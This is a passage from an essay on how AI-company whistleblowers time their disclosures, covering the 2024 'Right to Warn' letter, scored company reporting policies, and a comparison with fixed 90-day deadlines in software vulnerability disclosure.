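Frances Haugen's planning made others suspicious. In October a Facebook executive complained that news organisations had reportedly agreed to a public relations team's schedule in return for the documents. Politico reported that an organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, was handling her press relations in Europe. Haugen did time her disclosure for the greatest effect, as critics said, but she made little secret of it, and the timing had no bearing on whether the documents were authentic.

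Few people could copy Haugen's plan. She had lawyers, publicists and, by her own account, enough money from cryptocurrency to take the risk. Someone without these advantages may have to publish whenever a reporter is ready, and then answer questions about the date without help.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It came twelve days after OpenAI promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses. According to AIWI, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented the group without charge, had approached Daniel Kokotajlo after the first news reports about those clauses.

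Seven people signed the letter by name. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had worked at OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic. Of the six anonymous signatories, four still worked at OpenAI and two had left. Three AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

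The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments about them, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap if confidentiality agreements and the limits of whistleblower law did not stand in their way. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gags on criticism about risk.** A company would not make or enforce agreements against such criticism, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
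2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, in a way that let them verify their anonymity.
3. **A culture of open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. **No retaliation for going public as a last resort.** This would cover confidential information about risks, if other processes had failed.

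In the letter's fourth principle, the signatories accepted that people should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public until then. Under such a rule, an observer could ask whether a channel existed and whether the speaker had tried it, which is easier to answer than whether she had waited a suspicious length of time. But unlike the EU's whistleblower law, the letter set no period after which a process would count as having failed.

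OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

Platformer found only one specific allegation from Kokotajlo, about Microsoft's testing of Bing. It complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, and predicted that readers would interpret this letter according to what they already believed about AI safety. It still concluded that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

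The criticism is fair if the letter is meant as evidence that OpenAI was reckless. But the signatories were mainly asking for rules, which can be sensible without proof of recklessness. They partly disclosed their interests by listing their present and past AI employers, but they did not say who owned shares in those companies, and several signed anonymously.

### What the companies have adopted

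OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of it was public relations, given the earlier row over exit agreements. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Its policy on other misconduct remains internal. OpenAI expanded its policy a month later, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) described the result as the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

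The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on many features of their policies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows five companies and the features that matter most for judging timing.

| Company | Range of people covered | Anonymous two-way contact | Acknowledgement within 7 days | Feedback within 3 months | Protection for going to the press as a last resort or in imminent danger |
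|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral scored no more than 2 on any of these. A zero may just mean that the institute found no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, so its high scores are based partly on what it told the institute in a survey. Meta does not publish its full policy either.

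OpenAI's policy is public, so anyone can compare it with the scores, and some of them look wrong.

The main part of OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and others providing services to the company. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). When the institute asked which groups the policy protected from retaliation, OpenAI selected every option except former employees. A score of 7 is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy protects people who have already left.

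**Anonymity.** The zero for two-way contact seems to be a mistake. OpenAI says staff can report anonymously through its hotline and the company can reply without learning who they are. Anthropic uses an anonymous reporting system run by NAVEX, and Meta told the institute that it was developing a process for AI risks that would allow anonymous reports. However, these channels lead to the company, and the signatories of the 2024 letter also wanted one to regulators and an independent organisation.

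OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances. It sets no such times for what it calls AI safety concerns. It promises to tell people who raise these concerns when its review is finished, and it says the review is not a formal investigation. The two perfect scores do not reflect this difference.

If Ruth worked at OpenAI, the deadline for responding to her report could depend on why nobody had run the missing test. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so she should hear back within 30 days. But OpenAI also lists failure to comply with its safety framework as a safety concern, and safety concerns have no deadline. Ruth might not know whether the breach was intentional when she reported it. California's monthly updates also have no final date.

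The companies have made the most progress on the letter's first principle. The index's scores for protecting safety reports from secrecy and non-disparagement terms have changed little since the January edition. Google rose from 7 to 9, and Anthropic fell from 10 to 9. Only those two and OpenAI scored above 0. Meta still enforces its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

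On the fourth principle, the companies have promised much less. OpenAI told the institute that its policy broadly protected disclosure to outsiders, a category that included journalists, but added a note that referred only to government agencies. The policy itself protects going to the media only in its EU appendix. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and mishandling restricted data as misconduct. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired in October of similar misconduct, but they told NPR that it had punished them for being outspoken.

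Companies' reasonable worry about secrets does not explain why they keep their reporting procedures private. AIWI's *AI Companies* points out that such policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies in other industries publish them. It also cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. All nine AI companies scored zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work. If OpenAI published how long its safety reviews usually take, outsiders could tell whether a former employee who waited six months had been waiting for the company.

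Publishing such figures would cause a company some embarrassment, because a newspaper could present a rise in reports as a sign of trouble even though it might mean that staff trust the system more. Some employees now hesitate even to ask about the procedures. One told AIWI that asking felt uncomfortable, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the procedures.

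### What reporters can add

A newspaper could answer many questions about timing in two or three sentences. It could say when the source first made contact, whether that was before the company announced its share listing, and who chose the publication date. It could also say which claims rest on one person's word and which ones reporters confirmed from documents or other witnesses. For a story with many sources, the date of the first contact is the most useful of these details.

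Exact dates can identify an anonymous source. If 40 people knew about a missing test and only two of them left the company in January, a reporter who writes that the source "contacted us the week after leaving in January" has narrowed the possible sources from 40 to two. The reporter could instead write that the source "contacted us before the company announced its listing." This tells readers that the announcement didn't prompt the source to come forward, and it may leave all 40 people as possible sources. If even that is too risky, the reporter can say that the newspaper knows the date and is withholding it to protect the source.

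Reporters should also explain how each person who corroborated an account knew about it, so that readers can avoid counting one witness three times. "Several people confirmed the account" could mean that three people saw that the entry was missing from a test log, or that three people heard about it from the same colleague.

### Fixed dates in software security

Security researchers can settle the publication date before anyone disputes it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor (the company that makes the program) privately, then publishes after a set number of days, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before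 publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. Project Zero allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

On 11 January 2015, Google's Project Zero published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait and called the publication a "gotcha". Google competes with Microsoft, so it was natural to suspect that the date was chosen to embarrass Microsoft. But Project Zero had reported the flaw to Microsoft on 13 October 2014, exactly 90 days before publication, and Google applied the same 90-day limit to other vendors.

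A researcher would have published that day with or without a grudge, so the date was not evidence of one. Microsoft's other complaint was harder to answer, because publishing two days before a fix could expose its customers to attack, whatever the researcher's motive. The following month, Google introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix already scheduled.

A researcher can still choose when a fixed period starts. Someone who wanted to publish on the day of Ruth's employer's listing, 20 February 2026, would have had to notify the company 90 days earlier, on 22 November 2025. Outsiders rarely know a listing date that far ahead, so they would find it hard to hit one on purpose. In 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days will end. Anyone can then check whether the team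 kept to its date.

AI companies already invite outsiders to report software flaws to them. Anthropic, for example, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to evaluate such reports promptly. A former employee could likewise take an allegation to the company first, if it concerns something the company can fix. Ruth could have told her employer on 17 March 2025 that she would report the missing test to the Attorney General on 15 June unless the company ran it and published the result. She would be wise not to ask for anything else, since a demand for money would look like blackmail.

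The comparison with software has limits. A security researcher usually works outside the company, so it cannot fire her or cancel her shares. Ruth's employer could use the 90 days to restrict her access to records or prepare a lawsuit. If the model were dangerous, the public would also be exposed to it for the whole period. Ruth would at least have more legal protection if she set a deadline for going to a regulator rather than a newspaper.

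Disputes about culture or future risk fit the method much less well. A vendor can reproduce a software flaw, repair it and show that the repair works, and keeping the flaw secret until then protects users from attackers. Secrecy does little for the public when the complaint is that managers rush safety work. David Robinson could have given OpenAI 90 days' notice of his essay about its culture, but nobody could have said on the last day whether the company had fixed the problem. If OpenAI had announced a new safety committee on day 89, he would have had to decide for himself whether that was enough, and people would have started arguing about his motives again.
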